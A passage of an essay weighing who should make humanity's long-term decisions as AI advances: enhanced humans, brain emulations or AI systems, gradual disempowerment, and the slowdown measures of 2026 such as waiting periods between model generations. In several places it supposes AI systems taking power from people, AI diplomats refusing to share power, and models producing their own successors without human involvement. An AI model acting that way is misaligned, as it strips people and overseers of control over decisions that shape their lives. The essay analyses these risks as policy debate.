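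Brain implants would avoid that delay. Some people with paralysis already use them to move a cursor or produce speech, but these implants restore lost abilities, and nobody has shown that one can make a healthy person much cleverer. Enhanced humans are therefore unlikely to be ready to decide how AI arrives unless other people postpone it by decades. They could still make later choices if the earlier ones leave any open.

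### Emulated minds

An emulation is a simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person would. In 2024, biologists published a map of the roughly 139,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain and the connections between them. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. A map of the connections also leaves out much of how each neuron behaves. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, but still can't fully reproduce its behaviour on a computer.

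Advanced AI might do the missing research quickly, but AI systems could then take over many decisions before the first emulation existed.

The first emulation would remember a human life and probably share that person's values, but its successors might not share them. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of the few people who turn out to be the most productive. Assadi points out that competition could then change the copies, favouring those that enjoy work more or are more afraid of doing it badly. In an extreme case he takes from Bostrom, they might even stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete.

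An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience a century in about five weeks, so emulated societies could become as different from ours in a year as a human society would in a thousand. They would also need new rules for elections, since a candidate could make a million copies of one loyal supporter.

### AI systems

The last candidates could take power, as in the argument about the last fork, or people could give it to them. Assadi would say that humanity had chosen its future if some group of humans chose the systems' goals and the systems kept to them. In that sense, people could control everything that followed without making another decision.

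But that gives control only to the people who set the goals, and everyone born later has to live with their choice. *On the emergence of history's reins* quotes the writer C. S. Lewis, who similarly thought that if one age gained the power, through eugenics and scientific education, to make its descendants whatever it pleased, those descendants would be weaker, even if it left them wonderful machines.

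It could also be hard to say whether humans, AI systems or the two together had made a particular decision. A government might, for example, let AI systems draw up its plans and leave some of the judgements to humans.

### Losing influence without a fork

Marshall (2026) writes in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that the world is approaching a point at which key decisions could pass from humans to machines. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, think people could permanently lose their influence without reaching such a point. They call this gradual disempowerment, and it doesn't require either a sudden jump in what AI can do or machines that seek power.

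Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. That need would fade if AI could do most work more cheaply. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI would give it better ways to influence what they think. Losing influence in one area would also speed up its loss in others. People with less money would have less say in politics and culture, and could then do less to protect their income.

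Oil states provide some evidence for this. Governments that can fund themselves by selling oil need less from their citizens, and many of them are autocracies. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive such a change if they are already strong, though Norway still needs its people to work.

There might be a last year in which people could have turned back, but they might recognise it only afterwards, if at all. That year would be pivotal without being influential, like the time of MacAskill's hunter-gatherer.

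*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, estimates that the danger is about a tenth as great as that from extreme concentration of power or from misaligned AI. It argues that people could deal with the problems as they appeared. It also argues that handing decisions to AI needn't be bad, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might serve their interests better than they do.

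However, an AI system that serves one person well may not solve problems that people can only solve together. In an online discussion, *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of the paper's authors imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might agree on peace, but they might also race to be the first to commit to threats, or refuse to share power for fear of losing it later. The author isn't certain which is more likely, and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

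People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies, or by living on state payments funded by taxes on those companies. This could keep them rich for a long time. But they would rely on the law to protect their income, and if nobody needed their work, they could no longer defend that income by going on strike.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to challenge, because people who lose power slowly have time to object. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American voters showed their unhappiness about AI in the midterm elections. So far, then, people can still respond. But they would have to act while governments and companies still need them, and the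 early stages may be so comfortable that many people won't want to act.

### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

Some AI companies now say they want to keep that chance open. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic would do in the meantime.

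Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) and other sources. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay.

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait so that a model cannot produce its own successor without people. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* gives that wait as 60 to 90 days.

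These waits set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. Even if every other step were instant, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. If each generation doubled capability, it could grow about 67 million-fold in a year with the 14-day wait, and 16-fold with the 90-day wait. The 90-day wait could therefore keep change slow enough for people to follow, but the 14-day wait might not.

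OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published the same day as Amodei's sequel, deals more directly with who decides. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control a system vastly beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human capabilities grow.

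How fast the limits would rise depends on what counts as a human capability. If only biological improvements count, the limits would hardly rise for decades, because embryo selection is so slow. If what people can do with AI's help also counts, better AI would raise the limits that are supposed to restrain it.

OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, has a similar problem. Used alongside other tests, it measures how well a model predicts text. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did. Perplexity can help compare models, but it can't measure how far a model is above human intelligence.

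The critics mostly want more than either company has offered. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so he wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would have it restart the research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks even the highest standards Anthropic aims for are inadequate, and says its race towards superintelligence encourages others to race.

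An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an international deal could be even harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. American legislation has largely stalled. Stanton says this could change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

Six weeks is very little compared with the many years that Lifland wants, but the same delay would matter more in the middle of an intelligence explosion. If progress were ten times as fast as it is now, a six-week pause would hold back as much change as a pause of more than a year today. Competition would also be fiercest then, though, so companies would need rules that applied to their rivals too. The measures of 2026 may matter mainly as practice for such a pause, if governments make them compulsory in time.

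### Whether the deciders have to be like us

Most of these plans assume humans ought to keep control. Hanson doubts losing it would be as unusual as people think. Every generation has eventually lost control to successors with different values. Many of our ancestors would be horrified by how we live, but few of us think they should have been able to prevent it. Even without AI, our descendants would probably become very strange to us within a few centuries. Hanson regards AI systems as descendants too, because they grow out of human culture, and thinks much of the fear of AI is really a fear of change.

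Aguirre thinks AI succeeding humans would be different in kind from children succeeding their parents. He describes superhuman AI as a second species that could replace ours, and says the future would belong to it even if it treated us well. Children differ from their parents, but they inherit a human body and human emotions, and they spend years depending on the people they will replace. AI systems share none of this, though they learn from what people have written.

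Our ancestors lost control mostly by growing old and dying, but people alive now could also lose it to AI in the middle of their lives. They would have to live with the results, and they could object to losing their say.

Being replaced by AI systems or emulations would also carry a danger that no earlier change of generation did, because nobody knows whether these successors would be conscious. If they weren't, they could build a magnificent civilisation that nobody would be there to enjoy.

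Hanson's comparison is a good answer to people who object only that their successors will have different values. It doesn't answer the objections about living people's rights or about consciousness, but neither objection requires the deciders to be unenhanced. A woman whose parents chose her embryo for an extra three IQ points is conscious, grew up among humans and has as much right to vote as anyone else. Much larger changes could raise real doubts, but they would come gradually, and there is no obvious point at which people would stop being the right ones to decide.

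The case for keeping unenhanced humans in charge for now is more practical. They can hand over power later if they learn that their successors are conscious and decent, but those successors might never hand it back. That is a reason to delay an irreversible handover, but not to fix today's human values forever, which would treat later generations as Lewis feared.
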